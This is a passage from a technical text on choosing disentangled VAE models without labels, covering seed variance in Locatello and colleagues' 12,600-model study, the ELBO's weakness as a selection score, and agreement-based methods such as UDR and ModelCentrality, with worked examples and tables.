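The examples so far show that the ELBO can rank an entangled model first, but not how often this happens with neural networks trained on images. Measuring this requires data with known factors and a large pool of trained models. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues built such a pool and graded every model with scores that use the true factors. They then checked whether the ELBO, or any other score that needs no labels, could have been used to pick out the models that graded well.

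### The pool of models

Each of the six methods in the study adds regularization to the ordinary VAE objective, and a single weight or target sets its strength.

| Method | Added pressure | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Weight β on the KL term | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Keeps the KL term near a target that grows during training | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 (final target) |
| FactorVAE | Total correlation, estimated by a classifier | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
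| β-TCVAE | Total correlation, estimated from minibatches | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | Covariance of the encoder's means | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | Covariance of latents sampled from the encoder | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

With 50 seeds per strength and seven data sets, this makes 12,600 models, which take about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor. Four of the data sets were already in use: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB, which has grey images of objects under different lighting and from different angles. The other three are variants of dSprites that Locatello and colleagues made by colouring the shapes at random, filling the background with noise, or placing the shapes on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

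Every model used the same convolutional network, ten latents, the same optimiser and 300,000 training steps, so any difference between two models trained on the same data set comes from the method, the regularisation strength or the seed.

The models were graded on six scores, three of which are the FactorVAE score, the MIG and DCI disentanglement. The BetaVAE score of Higgins and colleagues is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor was held fixed in a batch of images. Modularity measures whether each latent coordinate carries information about at most one factor. The SAP score compares the prediction errors of the two coordinates that best predict each factor.

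### How much depends on the seed

To find out what determines these scores, Locatello and colleagues ran a regression for each score on each data set, first with the method as the only predictor and then with every combination of method and strength. A regression of this kind predicts, for each run, the average score of all runs in its category. If $y_{sr}$ is the score of run r at setting s, $\bar y_s$ the average at that setting and $\bar y$ the overall average, the share of variance left unexplained is

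$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_{s,r}(y_{sr}-\bar y_s)^2}{\sum_{s,r}(y_{sr}-\bar y)^2}$$

This share comes from the seed, which is the only difference between runs at the same setting. The percentages given earlier (37% for the method alone, 59% for method and strength, 41% for the seed) are averages, and the values for individual data sets differ widely. The next table shows these values, averaged over the six scores. Its last row comes from the extended journal version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which added MPI3D, a set of real images of a robotic arm.

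| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| MPI3D | 47% | 69% | 31% |

The share of variance explained differs even more between individual scores. On SmallNORB, method and strength explained 89% of the variance in DCI disentanglement. On Cars3D, they explained 4% of the variance in the BetaVAE score, and about 2% would be expected by chance with 36 categories and 1,800 runs. A large share for the method can also result from one method failing. AnnealedVAE did poorly on Scream-dSprites, which may account for much of the 63% in that row.

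A rough calculation shows how often seed effects make a model from a worse setting outscore one from a better setting. Suppose the setting averages and the seed effects are both normally distributed, with variance shares of 59% and 41%. If we draw two settings at random and train one model at each, the model from the worse setting scores higher with probability $\arccos(\sqrt{0.59})/\pi$, or about 22%. The probability is 31% with the variance shares for Noisy-dSprites and 14% with those for SmallNORB.

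Under the same assumptions, training one model at the best of the 36 settings would gain about 1.6 standard deviations over a model drawn at random from the pool. Picking the best of the 50 runs at that setting would add another 1.4. A rule that chooses only the setting therefore misses almost half of the possible gain.

### Correlations with the label-based scores

Locatello and colleagues tested four scores that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the latents. For each data set, they computed each one's rank correlation with each label-based score. Rank correlation replaces the values with their positions in a ranking, so it is 1 if two scores order the models identically, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For normally distributed scores with a rank correlation of 0.5, using the unsupervised score to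 choose between two random models gives the better one about 67% of the time. At a rank correlation of 0.2, this falls to 57%, not much better than chance.

They found some correlations but no clear pattern across data sets and scores, and concluded that selecting models by any of the four was unlikely to work in practice. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a short summary for practitioners, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) described the training metrics as "rather uncorrelated with disentanglement". Correlations with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the latents were no more dependable, ranging from mildly negative to mildly positive depending on the data set.

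We would expect roughly this mixture from the exchange argument in the previous section. Locatello and colleagues had no separate test set and scored the models on fresh draws from the training distribution. With exact training, selecting by the ELBO would therefore always pick the plain VAE, which is in the pool as the β-VAE with β = 1. That is a good choice only where regularisation doesn't help, and whether it helped varied by data set. When they plotted the median score over 50 seeds against regularisation strength, no method was best throughout, and no rule for setting the strength worked for any method on all data sets and scores. The correlation between the ELBO and disentanglement would then change sign with the data set. Real training is not exact, so this can only be part of the explanation.

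The total correlation failed as a score because it was computed on latents sampled from the encoder, whereas the representation is the encoder's mean. Most of the methods aim to make the latents independent, and the total correlation of the sampled latents generally fell as the regularization strength rose. The plain VAE had the highest total correlation on every data set except SmallNORB, so choosing the lowest total correlation and choosing the highest ELBO would tend to pick models from opposite ends of the grid. But for β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of the means rose substantially with the strength.

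Encoder noise can make sampled latents nearly uncorrelated even when their means are strongly correlated. If the means of two latents have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.99, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.99 to each, the sampled latents have a correlation of about 0.01. Under the Gaussian formula that Locatello and colleagues used, the total correlation of the sampled latents is about 0.00005 nats, while that of the means is 1.96 nats. A stronger penalty on the KL term pushes latents towards this state, with means near zero and a lot of noise. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

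One feature of the test limits what it can tell us about choosing among seeds. Each correlation pooled the runs of all methods and strengths on a data set, and pooling can hide or even reverse a relationship that holds at every single strength. Take six invented runs:

| Strength | ELBO (nats) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −80, −79, −78 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| β = 8 | −95, −94, −93 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |

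The ELBO orders the runs perfectly at each strength, yet the pooled rank correlation is −0.54. Someone who had already chosen β = 8 would still do well to pick the run with the highest ELBO. The published results don't suggest that real runs behave like this, but the pooled correlations can't rule it out. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 of their trained models, so anyone could repeat the test separately for each strength.

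### Settings carried over from labelled data

The most quoted numbers on model selection from the study are four percentages that do not involve the ELBO. Locatello and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with one labelled data set could find a good setting there and reuse it elsewhere. They simulated this 10,000 times:

1. Draw a data set, a label-based score and one of the 50 seeds at random.
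2. Among the models with that seed, find the method and strength with the highest score.
3. Take a model trained at this setting with another seed, either on the same data set or on a different one.
4. Compare it with a randomly chosen model from the same data set, using either the same score or a different one.

Each percentage is how often the model with the transferred setting did at least as well as the random one. The journal version repeated the simulation with one more data set and one more score.

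| Where the setting has to work | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%, or slightly more because ties count in favour of the transferred setting. The 80.7% comes from choosing with labels on the same data set where the model will be used, and with the same score used to evaluate it. None of the four percentages is a success rate for an unsupervised method, since all of them rely on labels in the second step. Locatello and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison for the ELBO.

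Even with labels, the rate stays well below 100%, mainly because scores vary with the random seed. Under the normal approximation used above, if we pick the best of 36 settings from one run each and train a new model with that setting, the new model should beat a random one about 83% of the time, close to the observed rate. Knowing the true average score of every setting would raise this only to about 90%.

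The third row, where labels exist for some other data set, is closest to a practitioner's situation. A rate of 59.3% is a small advantage, and part of it probably comes from pairs of nearly identical data sets. Good settings matched strongly and consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which differ only in colour.

### Disagreement among the scores

The second row of the table is in some ways more worrying. Only the label-based score changes, with the same images and models, yet the rate falls from 80.7% to 62.6%. If label-based scores differ this much on which settings are good, an unsupervised score could hardly correlate with all of them.

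The journal version examines this with two models trained on Shapes3D. In images generated by varying one latent at a time, the two seemed about equally disentangled, the second arguably more so. MIG is 0.66 for the first model and 0.33 for the second, while DCI disentanglement is 0.77 and 0.94 respectively, so the two scores rank the models in opposite orders.

These scores can rank models differently because they measure different properties. DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate captures only one factor, while the MIG measures whether each factor is captured by only one coordinate. In the disc example, suppose that one coordinate encodes position and two others encode size equally well. No coordinate mixes factors, so DCI disentanglement can be perfect, but the gap for size is zero, which lowers the MIG. Conversely, the MIG does not penalise a single coordinate that captures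 two factors. The scores also estimate the relation between factors and coordinates in different ways (mutual information, boosted decision trees or a linear classifier), and changing only this step can change the ranking of the models.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also reports a partial exception to the negative result for its seventh score, the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how little a coordinate moves when other factors change while its own factor stays fixed. On most data sets, IRS correlated better with the training metrics than the other scores did, and the settings it selected transferred better. But it agreed only weakly with the other label-based scores. Method and regularization strength explained between 82% and 97% of its variance, about 90% on average, so it hardly distinguishes between seeds. The training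 metrics also change systematically with regularization strength, so their correlation with IRS may reflect only this shared dependence.

Measurement error is a less likely explanation. Computing the scores twice with 10,000 labelled examples gave stable rankings, although the rankings were much less stable with only 100.

### How far the negative result reaches

The data sets were favourable to disentanglement because each had a small number of discrete factors that were independent and uniformly distributed, as most of the methods assume. If the ELBO is unreliable under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on data with correlated or unknown factors. However, nearly all the images were synthetic or very simple, and some of the models had not learned the factors at all. On Scream-dSprites, the reconstructions lost the shape. A model can raise its ELBO there by reproducing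 the background better, which is unrelated to the factors that the label-based scores measure.

Locatello and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance and did not extend the ranges after seeing results. This prevented them from tuning a favourite method, but some methods might have done better outside the chosen range. They also kept the architecture and the number of latents fixed, so their study does not show whether the ELBO can help to choose a network size or discard runs that have failed outright. It may well be useful for both.

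A further limitation is that all the models used a Bernoulli decoder, which treats every pixel as either black or white. That suits dSprites, whose images are binary, but the other six data sets contain intermediate values. For these, the reconstruction term is a cross-entropy and not the log-probability of the pixel values, so the ELBO is not strictly a lower bound on log p(x). It still rewards accurate reconstruction, but a proper likelihood for grey and coloured pixels could weight errors differently and change how the models rank.

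### Later results across seeds

Later work has mostly repeated the warning about seeds. Locatello (2021) summed up his research on the subject in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*. He still described unsupervised model selection as challenging in practice, but found that labels for a tiny fraction of the data could be enough to identify good models.

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of VAE on five data sets with three seeds each, for a total of 90 runs. On dSprites, the DCI disentanglement of the β-VAE with β = 4 ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 depending only on the seed, with a reported mean of 0.305. For DIP-VAE-II, the range was 0.096 to 0.314. The β-VAE was more stable on Shapes3D, where its standard deviation was only 0.011. Three seeds are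 enough to show that the spread can be large, but too few to estimate it precisely.

Such a spread makes single-seed comparisons hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues also varied β on dSprites using one seed, and DCI disentanglement was 0.094, 0.137, 0.471, 0.384 and 0.573 at β = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They interpret the dip at β = 8 as a sign of difficulty in selecting which latents to suppress. But the value at β = 4 is the best of the three seeds at that setting. With the worst seed, the score would have risen with every increase in β, so the dip may be due to chance.

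The same experiments give an estimate of this noise, because one of the six models, a β-TCVAE with a weight of 1 on every part of the KL term, has the same objective as the standard VAE. Any difference between these two models is therefore due to chance or implementation details. The table gives averages over the three seeds. For MPI3D it uses the MIG instead of DCI, because the DCI calculation failed for several runs on that dataset. CelebA is a set of face photographs with labelled attributes, many of which are correlated.

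| Data set | Score | Standard VAE | β-TCVAE, weights of 1 | β-VAE, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Shapes3D | DCI | 0.669 | 0.681 | 0.805 |
| MPI3D | MIG | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| CelebA | DCI | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| SmallNORB | DCI | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.223 |
| SmallNORB | MIG | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.115 |

Roy and colleagues name the standard VAE as the best model on CelebA, but its lead over the β-VAE is smaller than its lead over its own duplicate, so the difference could be noise. The differences on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D are larger than this noise. The β-VAE's extra weight on the KL term improved disentanglement on dSprites and Shapes3D but reduced it on MPI3D. On SmallNORB, whether the extra weight helped depends on the score used.

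Roy and colleagues did not test the ELBO as a selection criterion, but with exact training, selecting by it would pick the standard VAE over the β-VAE on all five data sets. That would be the right choice on MPI3D and the wrong one on dSprites and Shapes3D. Selecting by reconstruction error would have done worse on dSprites. It would have picked the VQ-VAE, which replaces the continuous latents with entries from a learned codebook and had the lowest DCI disentanglement and MIG of the six models.

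## Selecting by agreement between training runs

The ELBO and the other unsupervised scores that Locatello and colleagues tested are each computed from a single trained model. Another option is to compare models. If runs with different random seeds consistently learn the same latents, something in the data or the training method favours those latents, and they may be the true factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues turned this idea into a score, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*.

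### How UDR scores a model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several seeds at every setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but a different seed.
3. For each pair, run both encoders on the same images, measure how similar each latent of one model is to each latent of the other, and turn the resulting matrix into a pair score.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

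The main version computes the similarities with Lasso regression, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. The regression predicts each latent of one model from all the latents of the other, and the absolute values of the coefficients fill the matrix R. A second version uses the absolute Spearman rank correlation between latents. Because both versions take absolute values, the sign of a latent doesn't affect the similarities.

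Latents that carry no information should not count, so UDR ignores any latent whose posterior diverges from the prior by less than 0.01 nats. Duan and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but latents typically fall either far above it or far below it. With $d_i$ and $d_j$ informative latents in the two models, the pair score is

$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i+d_j}\left[\sum_{b}\frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_{a}\frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

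where the outer sums run over informative latents only. Each term is the largest entry in a column or row, multiplied by that entry's share of the column or row total. A term is close to 1 only if a latent has one strong match in the other model and no weaker ones.

Take two models of the disc images that have both learned position and size, but in opposite order, and a third model whose latents are at 45 degrees to the true factors. Ignoring encoder noise and the shrinkage from the Lasso penalty, the first model has these similarity matrices with the second and the third:

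$$R_{\text{aligned}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{rotated}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.71 & 0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

In the aligned matrix, each of the two rows and two columns contributes 1²/1 = 1, so the score is 4/4 = 1. In the rotated matrix, each contributes 0.5/1.41, so the score is 0.35. For an angle θ of up to 45 degrees between two models, the score is cos²θ/(cos θ + sin θ), which falls to 0.69 by 20 degrees.

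This calculation does not use the true factors, so two models that are both rotated 45 degrees from them still have the aligned matrix and a score of 1.

### Why runs agree, and on what

UDR assumes that disentangled runs learn similar representations and that entangled runs differ from one another. Duan and colleagues support the first assumption with the local-PCA account of Rolínek and colleagues. Because the variational gap gives a diagonal encoder preferred axes, repeated runs of a VAE on the same data set should learn the same axes. For the second assumption, they rely mostly on experiments in which neural networks reached similar performance with different internal representations.

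The theory implies only that runs will agree on the axes the encoder favors. Whether the true factors lie along those axes depends on the data. The next table applies UDR to the linear examples from earlier sections, using models trained on the ELBO without a sparsity penalty. It again ignores encoder noise and assumes uniformly random angles wherever nothing fixes the axes.

| Measurements | Encoder | Where runs end up | UDR | Average MCC |
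|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unequal strength | Diagonal | True factors | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, equal strength | Diagonal | Random angles | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Overlapping | Diagonal | 45° rotation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Overlapping | Full covariance | Random angles | 0.65 | 0.90 |

With overlapping measurements, the diagonal encoder makes every run converge to the same wrong rotation, so the UDR score is perfect. Using UDR to choose between the two encoders would select the diagonal one, although its runs have the lowest MCC that any rotation can give. The theory behind UDR predicts this failure, because the bias that makes disentangled runs agree also makes these entangled runs agree.

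Correlated factors can have the same effect. Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020) that if the true factors are correlated and the model's prior treats its latents as independent, the model can match the data distribution only with entangled latents. In the example with separate measurements of equal strength, suppose position and size have a correlation of 0.5. The principal directions are then their sum and their difference, and a linear VAE with a standard Gaussian prior learns these from every seed. UDR is 1, but the MCC is 0.68. Without the correlation, the runs would have disagreed, and a lower UDR would have indicated the problem.

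Träuble and colleagues also trained 4,260 models and found that correlations in the data carried over to the latents. Among 180 models trained on Shapes3D images in which object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement mixed these two factors in two of its latents. One latent followed the main line of the correlation and the other ran roughly across it, much as in the linear case.

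Duan and colleagues limit their claim about image data with independent factors to "non-adversarial" data sets, which would exclude the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues. But the β-VAEs that repeatedly entangled wall colour with orientation were trained on the original Shapes3D images, so entangled runs do not always differ from one another, even on a standard benchmark. If most restarts reach the same entangled solution, UDR will rank it highly.

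Scoring models without the true factors also has an advantage. Colour, for example, has several reasonable coordinate systems, such as hue and saturation or red, green and blue. A label-based score penalises a model for using a different system from the labels, while UDR gives a high score to any system on which the runs agree. However, UDR cannot distinguish a reasonable alternative from a bad one if the runs agree on both.

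### Evidence from 5,400 models

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models trained on three data sets, reusing models from the study by Locatello and colleagues. Two of the data sets, dSprites and Shapes3D, have complete labels, so the researchers could compare UDR's ranking with four label-based scores: the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
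|---|---|
| UDR with label-based scores, pairs within a setting | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| UDR with label-based scores, pairs across all settings | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Label-based scores with each other | 0.67 ± 0.20 |

Under the normal approximation used earlier, these values mean that UDR and a label-based score would agree on which of two random models is better roughly 69% or 71% of the time. Two label-based scores would agree 74% of the time. UDR therefore comes fairly close to the best result one could expect from any single score, without using labels.

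The averages cover three of the six methods, and the individual results vary widely. When UDR compared pairs of models within a setting, its correlation with the MIG ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, with both extremes coming from β-TCVAE on different data sets. Comparing models across settings narrowed the range to 0.67 to 0.79. To limit computation, the comparison across settings used only ten seeds per setting, so the figures of 0.54 and 0.60 do not come from the same pool of models.

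UDR needs surprisingly few comparisons. For β-VAEs on dSprites, the rank correlation with the BetaVAE score changed as follows with the number of other models that each model was compared with:

| Comparisons per model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.01 |

When UDR and the label-based scores disagreed, Duan and colleagues looked at how the images changed as they varied single latents. In one case, a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607), and the researchers judged the β-VAE to be clearly better disentangled. Such cases suggest that some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the label-based scores, though visual judgement is weak evidence.

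Two further tests examined whether UDR predicts how useful a representation is. The first measured fairness, meaning how little a classifier's predictions of one factor change when another, sensitive factor changes. UDR had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with fairness, compared with 0.72 for the label-based scores in earlier work. In the second, a reinforcement-learning agent had to sort coloured shapes into clusters. The correlation between UDR and how quickly the agent learned was 0.56, and the agent needed about 66% fewer steps with the highest-UDR representation than with the lowest. However, this test used only 30 representations, trained at three values of β with ten seeds each, so the result may mostly reflect the effect of β.

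The correlations between UDR and label-based scores have a similar weakness, because they pool runs with different regularisation strengths, as the tests of the ELBO did. The evidence for UDR is therefore stronger for choosing a hyperparameter setting than for choosing among runs with the same setting.

### Choosing a setting or a run

A model's UDR depends on the other models in the pool, which Duan and colleagues call the herd effect. If a setting produces one disentangled run and many entangled ones, the disentangled run gets a low score because it matches none of the others. With two factors and random angles, a run that matches the true factors exactly has a median score of about 0.65, the same as every other run.

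They therefore recommend choosing a setting by comparing models only with others at the same setting, then picking the setting with the highest typical score. They recommend choosing a run by comparing models across all settings, a variant they call UDR-A2A ("all-to-all"), because scores within a single setting tend towards the group's average.

A larger pool helps if good runs are scattered across settings. Suppose 20 of 60 two-factor models have the true axes and the other 40 are at random angles. When every model is compared with all the others, a model with the true axes has a median score of about 0.8, while one at 45 degrees to them has about 0.5. The models with the true axes stand out, though they are only a third of the pool, because the rest do not share any other rotation. But if the 20 models shared a wrong rotation, their median score would also be about 0.8.

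### The reward for learning fewer factors

UDR does not penalise a model for leaving out factors. If two runs both learn the disc's position and ignore its size, each has one informative latent, the two latents match, and the score is 1. If one of the runs also learns size, its extra latent has no match and the score falls to 2/3. So a setting where every run ignores size can score higher than one where half of the runs learn it.

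Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models with fewer factors often score higher in practice, because current methods achieve cleaner disentanglement by dropping factors. They suggest also reporting the number of informative latents, so that users can pick the best model for a given number.

The problem becomes serious if UDR guides an automatic search. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) trained a population of β-TCVAEs and repeatedly replaced settings that had low UDR with variations of those that had high UDR. The population consistently learned only the factors that changed the most pixels, and further training did not add others. One resulting model had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.210.

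Estermann and colleagues used this behaviour to learn the factors in rounds. After each round, they selected images in which the factors that the runs agreed on hardly varied, and trained again on that subset to find the next factors. They then used the latents from all rounds as substitute labels to train a final model. On dSprites and Shapes3D, this approach beat earlier unsupervised methods and came close to training with the true labels. High agreement was therefore a useful sign of clean latents, but it did not reliably show that the runs had found every factor.

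### Factor types and cost

UDR also assumes that each factor is a single continuous number and that latents increase or decrease steadily with it. Shape violates this assumption. If one run encodes three equally common shapes as 1, 2 and 3, and another encodes them as 2, 1 and 3, the correlation between the two latents is only 0.5, although each run gives shape its own latent. Rotation through a full circle also violates the assumption, because a single latent cannot represent it without a jump.

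The last limit is the amount of computation UDR requires. With six strengths and five seeds, it needs at least 30 trained models. At the rate of the study by Locatello and colleagues, training them takes about two days on one graphics processor, compared with ten hours for one run per strength. Comparing 60 models across settings requires 1,770 pairwise comparisons, but these can run in parallel.

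### ModelCentrality

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, start from the same premise but measure similarity differently. ModelCentrality treats each model in turn as if it were the true process:

1. Generate images from model j, recording the latents behind each one.
2. Run the encoder of model i on these images.
3. Compute the FactorVAE score of model i, using the latents of model j as the true factors.
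4. Average the scores in both directions to get the similarity of the pair.
5. Select the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.

The method selects the most central model in the pool, known as the medoid. Unlike UDR's Lasso version, it does not need latents to be linearly related. It also works with generative adversarial networks (GANs) that have an encoder. GANs learn to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

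Lin and colleagues compared the methods on dSprites, using 40 FactorVAE models and 76 models of InfoGAN-CR, their own GAN. The table shows the label-based scores of the selected models.

| Pool | Selected by | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | UDR (Lasso) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE | ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR | UDR (Lasso) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
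| InfoGAN-CR | ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

ModelCentrality did clearly better than UDR on the GANs. The average InfoGAN-CR run at a setting chosen with labels scored 0.88, 0.71 and 0.37, which was better than the run UDR chose. The GAN comparison is not a fair test of UDR's original purpose, because its theory concerns VAEs. The differences were small on the FactorVAEs, where UDR's choice had the higher MIG.

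Lin and colleagues report that UDR was only weakly correlated with label-based scores even for the FactorVAEs, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The choice of method and data may partly explain the difference. Duan and colleagues had found no FactorVAE with a high UDR on dSprites, so there may have been little agreement to detect. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the Lasso penalty, which needs tuning, and to the assumption of linear relations.

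Unlike UDR, ModelCentrality can miss a rotation between two models' latents. The FactorVAE score it uses depends only on which latent varies least when one factor is fixed. In the two-factor case without noise, if two models' latents are rotated by an angle θ relative to each other, fixing one latent of the first model leaves the second model's latents with variances proportional to sin²θ and cos²θ. The same latent always varies least unless θ is exactly 45 degrees. Two models 20 degrees apart therefore get a perfect similarity of 1, where UDR gives 0.69, so ModelCentrality could not choose among such models.

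Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues trained InfoGAN-CR on images of a teapot in every possible orientation, for which there is no unique disentangled set of coordinates, and were surprised that several runs learned roughly the same ones. They suspected the renderer's overhead lamp, which distinguishes the vertical axis from all others. When they placed the light at random in each image, the runs no longer learned a consistent set of axes. The agreement had come from the lighting, not from any natural way of dividing up rotations. Since InfoGAN-CR is a GAN, the agreement did not require a variational gap.

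### Ranking by training dynamics

In *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) compare networks by how they train rather than by their final latents. They assume that settings that disentangle well lead to similar training from every seed.

For a fixed set of images, the method records the activations of the decoder's hidden units after each pass through the training data. It computes how similar the images' activations are to one another after each pass, and how much each image's activations change between passes. It then places all runs at a setting in a common space and measures the distance between each pair of runs with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two samples differ. A setting's score is the average distance, and lower is better.

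With 25 seeds per setting, the ranking correlated at 0.61 with the BetaVAE score, 0.60 with the FactorVAE score and 0.69 with the MIG. With five seeds, these correlations fell to 0.54, 0.56 and 0.60. They are similar to UDR's but compare averages over whole settings, which removes the noise from individual seeds. The method scores only settings, so it cannot be used to choose a run. Holtz and colleagues tested it only on β-VAEs and dSprites. Its absolute correlations were 0.72 with fairness and 0.59 with the learning speed of a reinforcement-learning agent, close to those of the label-based scores.

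It is less clear why the method should detect disentanglement. If we rotate a model's latents and undo the rotation in the decoder's first layer, the hidden activations stay the same for every image. The method therefore could not distinguish a disentangled model from its rotated copy at any stage of training. The score can reflect disentanglement only indirectly, if settings that train stably also happen to disentangle well. For a fixed number of latents, the distance between runs also generally grew with β, which would mean that stronger regularisation makes disentanglement worse. Holtz and colleagues describe this result as agreeing with Higgins and colleagues, although Higgins and colleagues had introduced larger values of β to improve disentanglement.

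### Later tests

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) provide an independent comparison of UDR and ModelCentrality in *DAVA*. They trained 30 FactorVAEs and 30 β-TCVAEs on each of three data sets, with five seeds per setting. UDR's correlation with the label-based scores changed sign on MPI3D Toy, which contains simple renderings of a robotic arm. ModelCentrality did poorly on AbstractDSprites, a version of dSprites with coloured shapes and backgrounds.

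Using five seeds makes UDR noisier, but on the evidence above it should not reverse UDR's ranking. A possible explanation is that UDR tends to favour strong regularisation, which makes models drop factors, and that this hurts on robotic-arm images. Roy and colleagues' β-VAEs also had a lower MIG than the standard VAE on MPI3D.

Estermann and Wattenhofer propose an alternative that needs only one model. It compares images decoded from the encoder's usual latents with images decoded after drawing each latent coordinate independently. If a classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, the model gets a high score. The score correlated positively with the label-based scores on all three data sets. They claim only that passing the test is necessary for disentanglement, and a rotation of independent Gaussian factors would also pass. They had to exclude some FactorVAEs that scored highly because their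 decoders produced the same image for every latent.

More recent work has mostly applied agreement without testing it at scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* replaces UDR's pair score with the MCC between two runs and chooses settings by the median over all pairs. The MCC with the true factors typically rose and fell with this median, which supports using the median to choose settings. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still calls unsupervised model selection "a significant open problem" and tunes its models with ground-truth scores instead.

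Similar questions arise for sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activations into many features. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how consistently these features reappear across runs, and checks the measure on synthetic data with known features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many individual features rarely reappear, but that these unstable features lie in subspaces that do. In a toy model with known features, different runs recovered the correct subspace but with different axes. Runs can therefore have a low agreement score even when their representations are close to linearly equivalent and differ only by a rotation.

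*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Its decompositions matched only partly across seeds, and it suggests that there may be a whole space of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. It treats consistency as desirable, but faithfulness to what the network computes as closer to the real goal.

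## Two selections followed from start to finish

Lachapelle and colleagues had to choose a sparsity penalty for their mechanism-sparsity models. They decided that they could not choose it by goodness of fit, so they used agreement between runs with different random seeds. Because their data were simulated, they could also check the choice against the true factors. Researchers in a later project on the internal activations of language models had the same problem with a different kind of autoencoder.

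### Four simulated data sets

Each data set has 10 latents, 20 observed dimensions and a million examples. A randomly initialised neural network turns the latents into observations. The latents and the observations both have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In two data sets the latents depend on ten observed actions, and in the other two they depend on the latents at the previous time step.

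| Data set | What influences each latent | True edges, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, diagonal | One action of its own | 10 |
| Actions, non-diagonal | Two actions, each shared with another latent | 20 |
| Time, diagonal | Its own past value | 10 |
| Time, non-diagonal | Its own past value and those of all lower-numbered latents | 55 |

The learned models also have ten latents and use diagonal Gaussian encoders. Each edge of the learned graph is randomly on or off, and its trainable probability of being on starts close to one. With no penalty, all 100 edges stay on. Lachapelle and colleagues trained models with five seeds at each penalty strength.

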